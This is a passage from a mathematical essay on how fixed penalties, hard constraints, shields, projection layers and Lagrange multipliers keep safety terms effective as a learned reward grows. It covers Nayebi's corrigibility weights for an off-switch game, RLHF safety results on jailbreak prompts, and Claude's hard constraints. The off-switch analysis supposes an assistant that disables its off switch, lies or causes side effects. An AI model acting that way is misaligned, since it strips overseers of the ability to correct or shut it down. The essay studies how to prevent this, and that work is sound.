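$$J_r(\hat\pi) - w\,e \;\ge\; J_r(\pi^*) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e \;\le\; \frac{J_r(\hat\pi)-J_r(\pi^*)}{w}$$

The excess cannot be negative, so $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much reward as $\pi^*$. If all rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the two policies' rewards differ by at most $R_{\max}$, and the theorem follows.

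However, if rewards can range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, the difference can be as large as $2R_{\max}$, and the weight must be $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. Pandit and colleagues state the theorem for this wider range, but their proof assumes that $\pi^*$ earns a reward of at least zero.

The robot is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. Subtracting 8 from both rewards does not change the robot's preferences and leaves −2 for the safe route and 2 for the shortcut, so $R_{\max} = 2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the stated weight is 3.3. Shortcuts then add reward at a rate of 4 and penalty at a rate of 3.3, so the robot always takes the shortcut and exceeds its limit by 0.9. Doubling the weight to 6.7 brings the frequency of shortcuts back to 10%.

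The required weight depends on the spread between the highest and lowest reward, which is 4 in this example and stays the same if the designer adds a constant to every reward. The bound is still very conservative. It requires a weight of 400 to keep the robot's excess within 0.01, although any weight above 4 eliminates the excess.

A designer who has one clearly safe policy can do better. If that policy's average cost is below the limit by a margin $s$, putting it into the first inequality above gives

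$$\lambda^* \;\le\; \frac{J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_{\text{safe}})}{s} \;\le\; \frac{\text{spread of rewards}}{s}$$

For the robot, never taking the shortcut leaves a margin of 0.1, so any weight above 40 eliminates the excess. All these bounds grow in proportion to $\rho$. If a designer computes a sufficient weight once and freezes it, the guarantee holds only for the reward model used in that computation.

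### Training with a weight of 20

Pandit and colleagues' algorithm does not use $R_{\max}$. They chose a weight of 20 after trying several values. Their cost model outputs the probability that a response is harmful, a number between 0 and 1, and their training settings cap the size of scores at 50. If that cap is the only bound on the reward, the corrected theorem limits the average excess to 100/20 = 5, which guarantees nothing because the cost can never exceed 1. Guaranteeing an average excess of at most 0.05 would require a weight of 2,000.

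A weight of 20 may still be ample in practice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 20 means that the lower-scoring response would be preferred in only about one in 485 million comparisons. If the scores reflect real preference rates, few pairs of responses will have a gap close to that size. The protection then depends on the usual scale of the scores, which the theorem doesn't cover, and a larger scale would reduce it.

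The settings also list cost limits of −0.4 and −0.5. Since the cost cannot be negative, the average cost would always exceed these limits, and the rectified penalty would act as an ordinary fixed penalty. The negative limits may be sign errors, because Pandit and colleagues elsewhere treat 0.5 as the border between safe and unsafe.

Pandit and colleagues also varied the weight. With weights between 3 and 10, nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, moved into the safe region. With a weight of 30, every response was in the safe region, but many had low reward scores, and the model suppressed some answers that were safe and possibly useful. In theory, a heavier rectified penalty does not hurt a compliant policy. A penalty that was always active would explain the low scores and suppressed answers, and so would a cost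 model that overrated the danger of harmless answers. The test is only a rough guide to the right weight, because the lower weights changed during training while the weight of 30 stayed fixed, and because Pandit and colleagues used their own cost model to judge the safety of the results.

Human judges compared the trained model with three others on 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks. Counting a tie as half a win, the trained model won 59.5% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' method, on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness. Its safety advantage was small over SACPO, an earlier method that aligns a model in steps, and P-SACPO, a variant. The trained model won 51.9% of comparisons with SACPO on harmlessness and 60.0% on helpfulness, and 51.3% and 57.4% against P-SACPO.

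Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the objective, so they also trained models with only one of the two changes. Human judges rated the responses to prompts from the researchers' own collection and to the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public test.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench | Safe and helpful, JailbreakBench |
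|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New | Lagrange multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New | Rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The new cost model alone improved safety more than the new objective did, and using both improved it by more than the sum of the separate gains. These results are encouraging for a fixed weight, at least with a good cost model. But every run used the same reward model, so they don't show what happens when the reward model's scale changes.

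Pandit and colleagues also apply the penalty without further training. The model generates several candidate responses, and a program picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a rectified penalty on that response's own cost. In a test with 80 prompts and ten candidates per prompt, an expert judged 76 of the chosen responses safe, compared with 49 when the same procedure used the Safe RLHF model.

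They describe the penalty on individual responses as more conservative, because the average of the individual penalties is never smaller than the penalty on the average. But for the robot, it would fail at a smaller $\rho$. Each shortcut exceeds the limit of 0.1 by 0.9 and incurs a penalty of 4.5, so the robot always takes the shortcut once $4\rho$ exceeds 4.5, at $\rho = 1.125$. The individual penalty is larger when shortcuts are rare, but the two penalties are equal when the robot takes one on every trip, so penalizing individual responses makes occasional shortcuts less attractive relative to constant ones.

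### Weights that put safety first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses large weights to imitate a *lexicographic* ranking, in which the second criterion matters only when the first is tied. If safety ranks first, no amount of usefulness can make up for a loss of safety. A weighted sum can produce the same choices if every gain in safety outweighs everything the lower-ranked terms could add.

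In a game about an off switch, an assistant has three options: it can act at once, which disables the switch; propose the action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the assistant off; or switch itself off. The aim is *corrigibility*, meaning that the assistant lets people correct it or shut it down. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, $\alpha_1U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5U_5$, with weights in decreasing order.

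| Utility | Range | What earns a high value |
|---|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | −1 or 1 | Waiting for approval |
| $U_2$, switch access | −1 to 0 | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | −1 or 1 | Making only true statements |
| $U_4$, caution | −1 to 0 | Having little effect on what other goals could still achieve |
| $U_5$, task | −B to B | Being useful |

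The first four utilities correspond to frozen safety terms and the fifth to the learned reward. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single round always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids side effects, provided that three conditions hold:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5 \qquad\text{(W1)}$$
$$\alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5 \qquad\text{(W2)}$$
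$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5 \qquad\text{(W3)}$$

Each condition compares a guaranteed gain with the worst possible loss. An assistant that waits instead of acting gains 2 on deference and at worst loses 2 on truthfulness, 1 on caution and $2B$ on the task. Halving these numbers gives W1. An assistant that tells the truth instead of lying gains 2 on truthfulness and risks the same losses on caution and the task, which gives W2. In W3, $|c_{\min}|$ must be the smallest side effect that the caution measure can register, because avoiding that effect must be worth more than the full range of the task utility. The weight $\alpha_2$ does not appear in any condition because waiting already keeps the switch working.

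With $\alpha_5 = 1$, the conditions and the required order of the weights give these minimums:

| Task bound B | Smallest side effect | Caution and truthfulness weights must exceed | Deference weight must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 200 | 310 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 3,100 |

The required weights grow in proportion to $B$, and a more sensitive measure of side effects raises them further. In the 2026 workshop version, Nayebi suggests rounding side effects up to multiples of a fixed step. With steps of 0.1, the caution weight only needs to exceed $20B$, even if the underlying measure can register much smaller effects.

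Multiplying the task utility by $\rho$ turns $B$ into $\rho B$. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 5, 4 and 1, with $B = 1$ and a smallest side effect of 1. All three conditions hold at $\rho = 1$ and continue to hold until $\rho$ reaches 2, when W3 fails.

The guarantee weakens before that. Nayebi also allows for errors in the learned utilities and in the assistant's planning, and bounds the probability of unsafe behaviour in a single round by

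$$\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{planning}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big)$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{planning}}$ is the utility lost through imperfect planning, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned total, and the margins are

$$\Delta_1 = 2\alpha_1-2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5,\quad \Delta_2 = 2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5,\quad \Delta_3 = |c_{\min}|\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5$$

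For the weights above, the margins are 4, 4 and 2, so the first bracket equals 1. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of unsafe behaviour is at most 5%. At $\rho = 1.5$ the margins shrink to 3, 3 and 1, and the same errors give a bound of 8.3%. At $\rho = 2$ the third margin is zero and there is no bound.

Nayebi's proofs assume a bounded task utility. A designer can enforce the bound by clipping, which replaces any value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted value. Clipping would protect the delivery robot in its original form. If no reward can exceed 10, then at $\rho = 2$ both routes earn 10, and the penalty of 5 leaves the safe route ahead. However, the robot can no longer distinguish between good and excellent routes.

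For clipping to work in every case, the penalty must also be larger than the full width of the permitted range. With the shifted rewards of −2 and 2 and clipping at ±10, the gap at $\rho = 2$ is 8, and the robot takes the shortcut despite the clipping. A weight above 20 would prevent this at any $\rho$.

### Looking beyond the current round

Real assistants act over many rounds, and an unsafe action now could bring rewards later. For this case Nayebi adds the condition that every margin must exceed

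$$\frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad B_{\max} = \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The threshold is the largest total loss that a change in the current round could cause in later rounds, which would occur if every utility fell from its best value to its worst in all of those rounds.

This condition is much more restrictive than it looks, because the sum of all the weights is on one side and each single margin is on the other. Measure the weights in units of $\alpha_4$, so that $\alpha_4 = 1$, and make the task term negligible, which is the most favourable case. The third margin is then at most 1, so the threshold must be below 1. The other weights cannot be small either. The order of the weights requires $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ to exceed 1, and the first margin requires $2\alpha_1$ to exceed 3 plus the threshold. As the threshold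 approaches 1, $\alpha_1$ must therefore be at least 2, and the four weights add up to at least $2+1+1+1=5$. This gives

$$\frac{2\cdot 5\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} < 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma < \frac1{11}$$

The third margin and the order of the weights alone require $\gamma$ to be below 1/9, and adding the first margin lowers the limit to 1/11. If the smallest side effect is 0.1 instead of 1, the limit falls to about 0.011. Discount factors are usually just under 1, far above these limits. At $\gamma = 1/11$, a unit of utility counts about 9% as much next round as it does this round, and less than 1% as much two rounds ahead.

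Nayebi's proof gives a limit of 1/3 for a smallest side effect of 1. Nayebi checks the margins one at a time and notes that raising $\alpha_1$, for example, raises the first margin faster than the threshold. But raising $\alpha_1$ also raises the threshold for the other two margins. At $\gamma = 1/4$, the third margin is at most $\alpha_4$ but would have to exceed two-thirds of a sum larger than $4\alpha_4$.

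Nayebi recommends clipping the reward for higher discount factors. Clipping only the task utility does not help, because it is already negligible in the calculation above. If a designer clips each round's total reward to between $-M$ and $M$, no margin can exceed $2M$, but later rounds can be worth up to $2M\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The margin can exceed that amount only if $\gamma$ is below 1/2, which is far below the usual values.

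The July 2025 version and the 2026 workshop version state the condition in the same form, but Nayebi's description of the result changed. Nayebi called it an implementable framework in the first abstract and a complete formal solution for the off-switch game in the November 2025 revision. The workshop version adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. The first version also proposed enlarging the gaps between weights as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This cannot work under the condition as stated, because the limit of 1/11 holds for every choice of weights.

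The condition may be stricter than necessary, though. The safety utilities are mostly tests of a single step, and waiting earns full marks for deference in every round, whatever happened earlier. Suppose that fully safe behaviour always remains possible. An assistant that behaves safely now then gives up nothing on safety later, and only the task utility can make an unsafe action worthwhile. Across all rounds the task term can differ by at most $2B\alpha_5/(1-\gamma)$, so the assistant stays safe if

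$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B\alpha_5}{|c_{\min}|(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \alpha_1,\alpha_3 > \frac{B\alpha_5}{1-\gamma}$$

A designer can meet these conditions at any discount factor below 1, but the further ahead a system plans, the larger the fixed penalty has to be. If the smallest side effect is 1, the caution weight must exceed $2B$ in a single round, $200B$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, and $2{,}000B$ at $\gamma = 0.999$.

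### Trade-offs that no weight can produce

An ordinary fixed penalty sometimes has no right weight. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which a system chooses a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. It tries to minimize its loss, $\cos x$, and its cost is $\sin x$. If the cost limit is 0.6, the best permitted choice has a cost of 0.6 and a loss of 0.8.

With a fixed penalty, the system minimises $\cos x + w\sin x$. This curve bends downwards across the interval, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. If $w$ is below 1, the system chooses $x = \pi/2$, where the loss is 0 and the cost is 1. If $w$ is above 1, it chooses $x = 0$, where the cost is 0 but the loss is 1. At $w = 1$ the two ends tie. No weight gives the best permitted choice, and even the correct Lagrange multiplier, 0.75, gives a cost of 1.

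A rectified penalty solves the example only if its weight is at least 2. At $x = \pi/2$ the loss is lower by 0.8 and the excess cost is 0.4, so the penalty offsets the gain only if $0.4w \ge 0.8$. A weight of 1 therefore fails, even though it is above the multiplier of 0.75. The rule that any weight above the multiplier is enough depends on the system being able to choose at random. A system that chose $x = \pi/2$ 60% of the time and $x = 0$ otherwise would have an average cost of 0.6 and an average loss of only 0.4. Its multiplier would be 1, and a rectified penalty with any weight above 1 would keep the average cost at 0.6. Multiplying the loss by $\rho$ multiplies each of these thresholds by $\rho$.

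Experiments on simulated robots had shown similar all-or-nothing behaviour by 2017. Researchers rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. They tried fixed weights of 1, 5 and 50. With a weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and committed a huge number of violations. With a weight of 5, it committed few violations but never learned to earn any reward. A constrained method that recomputed the weight at every update kept violations close to the limit. Some fixed weight between 1 and 5 might have worked, so the experiment is stronger evidence that weights are hard to choose than that no suitable weight existed.

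Finding a suitable weight can require repeated training. In one example, Ramirez and colleagues wanted to train a neural network with at least half of its connections removed. Starting from one weight that was too low and one that was too high, they had to train the network five more times, halving the interval each time, to find a satisfactory weight. A designer who chose the robot's penalty weight this way would have to repeat the search after every refit that changed the reward's scale.

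Ramirez and colleagues criticize only fixed weighted sums used for non-negotiable requirements. They exempt penalties that apply only to violations, and they accept ordinary penalties for soft preferences, which have no clear threshold. They also acknowledge that constrained training can be harder to carry out, and that a system that meets a limit on its training data may still exceed it on new data.

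## Do hard constraints remove the problem?

In the previous section, a weight was sufficient only if it grew in proportion to the learned reward. A hard constraint has no weight, and the system chooses the permitted option with the highest reward. Let the *feasible set* $F$ be the set of permitted options. The designer fixes $F$ by choosing the cost function and the cost limit, without using the learned reward.

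Suppose $y^*$ is the best option in $F$, so that $R(y^*) \ge R(y)$ for every $y$ in $F$. Multiplying both sides by a positive $\rho$ preserves the inequality, and dividing by $\rho$ brings the original back. Therefore

$$\arg\max_{y\in F}\,\rho R(y) \;=\; \arg\max_{y\in F}\,R(y) \qquad\text{for every } \rho>0$$

The system searches only $F$, whatever reward replaces $R$, so no change to the learned reward can make it choose an option outside $F$.

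If cost must be zero, the delivery robot can take only the safe route. It takes that route at $\rho = 1$, at $\rho = 2$, where the penalty of 5 failed, and at $\rho = 1{,}000{,}000$. It would do the same if a faulty refit gave the shortcut a reward of ten billion. The proof also covers limits on averages if we replace options with policies. For example, suppose the robot may take the shortcut on at most 10% of trips. If $p$ is the fraction of trips on which it takes the shortcut, its reward $\rho(6+4p)$ rises with $p$ at every $\rho$, so the best frequency is always 10%.

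Scale can still affect the choice among permitted options. Suppose there is also a canal path with a reward of 5 and a cost of 0. If the objective includes a KL term with $\beta = 1$, and the reference model takes the two safe routes equally often, the robot never takes the shortcut, but it takes the original safe route 73% of the time at $\rho = 1$ and 95% at $\rho = 3$.

All of this assumes that something keeps the system inside $F$, which is the difficult part in practice.

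### Blocking unsafe actions

In *shielding*, a separate program checks each action against a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places this program either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add up to 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93.

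An algorithm works out such rules by treating safety as a game against an imagined opponent, who chooses how the environment responds within the limits of the designer's model. The algorithm finds every state from which the system can stay safe whatever the opponent does, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of those states. The tank's game had 602 states, and computing a shield took less than a second. If a one-way street led only to the crowded square, the delivery robot's shield would have to block the turn into that street, even though the street itself is harmless.

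The shield has to stay on after training because the robot has no reason to stop proposing the shortcut. If it proposes the shortcut, the shield sends it along the safe route and it earns 6, the same as if it had proposed the safe route. A designer can punish unsafe proposals, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still make them. In their driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

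### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

A list of safe actions is impractical when an action is a steering angle or a motor force, which can take infinitely many values. For such cases, *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) adds a *safety layer* that changes the proposed action as little as possible to meet the limits, an operation called *projection* onto the safe set.

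Their layer uses a simple model of consequences. If $\bar c$ is the current value of some safety measurement, such as a temperature, the model predicts that action $a$ will change it to $\bar c + g^\top a$. A neural network supplies the sensitivities $g$ for each state. If the limit is $C$ and only one limit matters at a time, the corrected action is

$$\tilde a = a - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(\frac{\bar c + g^\top a - C}{g^\top g},\;0\right)$$

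The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. When there is no excess, $\lambda$ is zero and the action does not change. Neither the reward nor $\rho$ appears in the formula.

Suppose that each morning the robot's policy sets the share of the day's trips that will use the shortcut. The limit is 0.1, $\bar c$ is 0 and $g$ is 1. If the policy proposes a share of 1, then $\lambda = 0.9$ and the layer reduces the share to 0.1.

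However, projection can make learning harder. Proposals of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 all become 0.1 and all earn 6.4, so the learner gets no information about which was closest to the limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. It does no harm while 0.1 is the best permitted share. But if the best share fell to 0.05, a policy proposing 0.8 would earn no more by proposing 0.7, and might never reach 0.05. When an action has several components, the learning signal disappears in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this can leave training stuck indefinitely, and describes an alternative correction, the ray mask, that preserves the signal in every direction.

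The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a fixed weight times the squared size of the correction. Growth in $\rho$ weakens this penalty as it would any other term with a fixed weight. But here the penalty only helps the policy learn. If it becomes too weak, the policy may learn badly, but the projection still keeps the robot's share of shortcuts at 0.1 or below.

### Ranking safety before reward

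Both methods need a limit, but a designer may not know what level of safety is achievable. A true lexicographic method instead looks for the safest behaviour available and uses reward to break ties, without adding safety and reward together. Nayebi only imitates this with large gaps between weights.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that separately estimates each action's long-run value for each objective. When safety is the top priority, the algorithm keeps only the actions whose estimated cost is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the lowest, then picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

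The tolerance is necessary because learned estimates are almost never exactly equal. The robot's safe route and the canal path both have a true cost of 0, but the estimates might be 0.003 and 0.002. With no tolerance, the robot would always take the canal path and earn 5 instead of 6. With a tolerance of 0.01, the two routes tie on safety, so the robot picks the one with the higher reward.

The shortcut has a cost of 1, so any tolerance below 1 excludes it, and a tolerance of 1 or more allows it. That threshold is in units of cost and does not depend on $\rho$. The basic version of the algorithm also applies $\tau$ to the reward, where scale does matter, but only to choose among actions that have already passed the safety test.

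Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches the exact lexicographic optimum if the tolerance $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. In general, nobody can know that difference in advance. For an arbitrary $\tau$, they prove that the total discounted cost eventually exceeds the minimum by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 allows an extra cost of up to 1, which is the cost of one trip across the square. They also suggest setting the tolerance as a proportion of the best value. That would fail for the robot because its lowest cost is 0, so the tolerance would also be 0.

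A second version of the method trains a policy directly. It turns the safety ranking into a constraint that safety must stay within $\tau$ of the best level found so far, and enforces the constraint with Lagrange multipliers. Such methods require that some policy exceed the required safety level. Without the tolerance $\tau$, this would be impossible, because that policy would have to be safer than the safest one. The ranking is a hard constraint in the formal problem, but during training its enforcement depends on the multipliers.

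The experiments show how a correct ranking can still produce unsafe behaviour. In one simulation, a car earned 10 for getting through a busy intersection and incurred a cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm, lexicographic or not, collided about as often as a random driver but learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but it is a serious failure for a frozen safety term, because the reward alone determines behaviour when training cannot find a safer policy. In a grid with unsafe squares, by contrast, one lexicographic learner was the safest of the algorithms tested but earned no reward.

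### A comparison on heating and cooling

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared penalties with hard constraints on a single task, the Smart Buildings Challenge. In this competition, one controller runs the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of buildings it has never seen. The score is a weighted sum of discomfort (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2), and lower is better. Chen and colleagues treated a comfortable temperature in every zone as the requirement. Discomfort corresponds to the safety term, and energy and carbon to the reward with its sign reversed, although nobody had fitted them from human judgements.

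The first controllers predicted the next temperature with a model and searched for the best action every five minutes. The hard version considered only actions that the model predicted would keep every zone comfortable. The soft version was identical except that it considered all actions and added $w$ times the predicted deviation.

The soft version's actions depend only on the relative weight of the terms, so dividing $w$ by ten has the same effect as multiplying the energy and carbon terms by ten. The second column of the table restates the weights this way. Scores are in thousandths per step.

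| Treatment | Equivalent growth of the other terms at w = 100,000 | Score, 30 training scenarios | Discomfort part | Score, 48 unseen buildings | Discomfort part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | any | 8.50 | 0.16 | 11.06 | 0.59 |
| Penalty, w = 100,000 | 1 | 8.50 | 0.16 | 11.06 | 0.59 |
| Penalty, w = 10,000 | 10 | 8.48 | 0.16 | 11.49 | 1.10 |
| Penalty, w = 3,000 | 33 | 9.14 | 1.04 | 52.97 | 44.75 |
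| Penalty, w = 1,000 | 100 | 142.2 | 137.5 | 630.9 | 629.0 |

This is close to a direct measurement of a fixed penalty failing as the rest of the objective grows. The largest penalty weight reproduces the hard constraint, as expected from the theory of exact penalties. On the training scenarios, there is no visible loss of comfort when the rest of the objective grows tenfold, but discomfort rises by a factor of about 860 when it grows a hundredfold.

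How the penalty compared with the hard constraint also depended on the building. The best penalty weight on the training scenarios, 10,000, scored 0.2% better than the hard constraint there but 3.9% worse on the unseen buildings. In Phoenix it was 11.6% worse, while in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore nothing changed. The results differed because the requirement's Lagrange multiplier, or *shadow price*, varies with building and climate. A designer could set the weight far above every possible shadow price, but the penalty would then do the same as the hard constraint, which needs no weight.

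The hard constraint is not always the better choice. On the training scenarios, Chen and colleagues estimated that each unit of extra discomfort saved about 0.15 units of weighted energy and carbon. The competition's weight of 0.6 on comfort is about four times that, so meeting the requirement was worth the extra energy and carbon. When they rescored the same runs with a comfort weight of 0.006, the penalty with $w = 1{,}000$ scored 28% better than the hard constraint.

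The second set of controllers learned with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One penalised discomfort with a fixed weight, the same one the competition used. Another had a Lagrange multiplier that started at that weight and rose while discomfort was above a threshold. The third had a projection layer that moved each action to the nearest one the model predicted would be comfortable. The table shows the total loss on four held-out scenarios, in thousandths per step, with the discomfort part in brackets.

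| Training steps | Projection | Fixed penalty | Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 61.4 (0.14) | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) |
| 400,000 | 43.7 (0.10) | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) |
| 1.2 million | 40.0 (0.12) | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) |
| 3 million | 57.2 (0.13) | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) |

Projection kept discomfort low from the first evaluation to the last. The multiplier ended with the lowest total loss, but with about 12 times as much discomfort as projection. Which result is better depends on whether the requirement is a preference or a true limit.

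The learner trained with the fixed penalty never learned to meet the requirement, even though the penalty's weight was about four times the estimated shadow price, which should be enough in theory. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training signal was too diluted because all the zones in a building shared one reward. The multiplier, which reached 61 and 50 in the two longest runs, would have amplified that signal.

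The projected learner's energy and carbon results worsened after about 1.3 million steps in both long runs. Chen and colleagues did not find the cause. The algorithm may have attributed the results of the corrected action to the action the policy proposed, which would fit Markgraf and colleagues' account of aliasing. But aliasing is present from the first step, so it does not by itself explain why the decline began so late.

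The designer also had to supply different things for each treatment. The fixed penalty needed only the competition's score, the multiplier needed a threshold and a step size, and projection needed a model that could translate a temperature limit into a set of permitted actions. That model helped a lot when the controller could search with it directly. On the competition's hidden buildings, the hard-constrained search scored 0.0119, against 0.0354 for the best learned policy (lower is better). All these results come from one simulator, and the longest training runs had only two repetitions per treatment.

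### What a hard constraint costs

A designer who wants a hard constraint must be able to check an action before the system takes it. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of shielding, but argue that it is unavoidable when the set of safe actions depends on the situation. They add that the model used for this check can be crude. The only information the shield for their simulated car needed was on which side a wall was less than 60 pixels away.

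Harm in a chatbot's answer is much harder to check because it depends on what the answer means. Ramirez and colleagues, who favour constraints, concede that deep learning problems often lack the structure that projection requires. A designer could reject every response that a cost model scores above zero, but $F$ would be only as reliable as that model.

Errors in the check directly affect behaviour. If the robot's map wrongly shows the square as empty, the shortcut is in $F$, and the robot takes it at every $\rho$. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) studied shields whose designers had to estimate the environment's probabilities from samples. Shields built as if the estimates were exact often missed the required safety level when there were few samples.

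Their solution is to put a confidence interval around each probability and assume the worst value inside it. Suppose the robot may cross a square only if the chance of an accident is at most 1%. After 10 test crossings without an accident, the simple estimate is 0%, so an ordinary shield would allow the crossing. But the upper end of a 95% interval is $1 - 0.025^{1/10}$, or 31%, so the cautious shield would forbid it. It would take 368 crossings without an accident to bring the upper end below 1%.

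In simulations, the cautious shields met the required safety level, and as samples accumulated, their rewards approached those of a shield built with perfect knowledge. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, so the measured safety rates are rough. With too few samples, the intervals in one version of Pac-Man were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

This is one way for the feasible set to be empty, and the set can also become empty during operation. If both of the robot's routes pass through crowded squares, a rule against entering them leaves no permitted route. The choice of fallback then matters as much as the constraint. When no action met the constraint, Chen and colleagues' hard-constrained controller reduced the violation as far as possible and considered energy second, which keeps the constraint ahead of energy at any scale. Their projected learner instead applied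 the policy's action unchanged, so the constraint had no effect when it was hardest to meet.

Planning ahead can avoid many of these cases. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one action available if the model is right and the system starts in a state from which it can stay safe. Another solution is to include an action that is always permitted, such as waiting at the depot. This works for a delivery robot, but not for a car in the fast lane, where stopping can be dangerous.

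A strict ranking can also sacrifice a large benefit for a tiny gain in safety. If one route has a safety cost of 0.010 and a reward of 6, and another has a safety cost of 0.011 and a reward of 600, a lexicographic robot without a tolerance takes the first. A tolerance of 0.002 or a cost limit of 0.02 would reverse the choice. But within the tolerance or limit only the reward counts, so either one has to be small enough that the designer would accept that much extra harm for any gain in reward, however trivial.

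### Firm rules in a language model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reserves firm rules for a few flagrant, high-stakes cases and relies on judgement elsewhere. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls these rules hard constraints and includes among them never assisting in a bioweapons attack. Hard constraints restrict what Claude does but do not require it to prevent such attacks by others, so Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing. Anthropic accepts that this has bad implications in some cases. For example, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop someone else's far more dangerous attack. In return, Anthropic expects firm rules to make behaviour more predictable and easier to test.

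But a rule that a model learns in training is a disposition, not a mathematical constraint. A language model normally gives every next word some positive probability, so training can make a forbidden answer extremely unlikely but not impossible. The proof that $\rho$ has no effect therefore does not apply, and later training could weaken the disposition. Anthropic says that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. A separate filter that blocks forbidden answers would be closer to a shield, although it would still let through any harmful answer it failed to detect.

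## Does a Lagrange multiplier keep up when the learned reward grows?

A Lagrange multiplier does not require anyone to check an action before the system takes it. Training only has to measure the policy's average cost and compare it with the limit. After each measurement, it changes the penalty coefficient by this rule:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d),\; 0\big)$$

Here $k$ counts the updates, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far $\lambda$ moves for a given excess cost. The multiplier never goes below zero, because a negative penalty would reward the system for causing harm. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant in safe reinforcement learning without a model of the environment.

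Suppose the delivery robot may take the shortcut on at most 10% of trips, and training starts with $\lambda = 0$, $\rho = 1$ and a step size of 0.1. A shortcut earns 4 more reward than the safe route, so the robot takes it on every trip while $\lambda$ is below 4. This exceeds the limit by 0.9, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.09 per update and passes 4 at the 45th. The robot then takes the safe route on every trip, which is 0.1 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.01 per update until it drops below 4 again. From then on, the robot takes only shortcuts in about one update out of ten and none in the others, so shortcuts average 10% of trips without anyone having to know the right penalty in advance.

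### Why the multiplier has to work against the policy

Training updates the policy to raise the objective $J_r - \lambda(J_c - d)$ and updates the multiplier $\lambda$ to lower it. The slope of the objective with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c - d)$, so lowering the objective means raising $\lambda$ whenever the cost $J_c$ exceeds the limit $d$.

If an engineer gets this sign wrong, training changes $\lambda$ to raise the objective, and whether the robot always or never takes the shortcut depends on where $\lambda$ starts. If $\lambda$ starts at 3, the robot takes every shortcut and each update cuts $\lambda$ by 0.09. The penalty disappears after 34 updates, while the objective rises steadily from 7.3 to 10. If $\lambda$ starts at 5, the robot stays on the safe route and $\lambda$ grows forever, because the objective includes a bonus of $\lambda$ times the unused allowance of 0.1.

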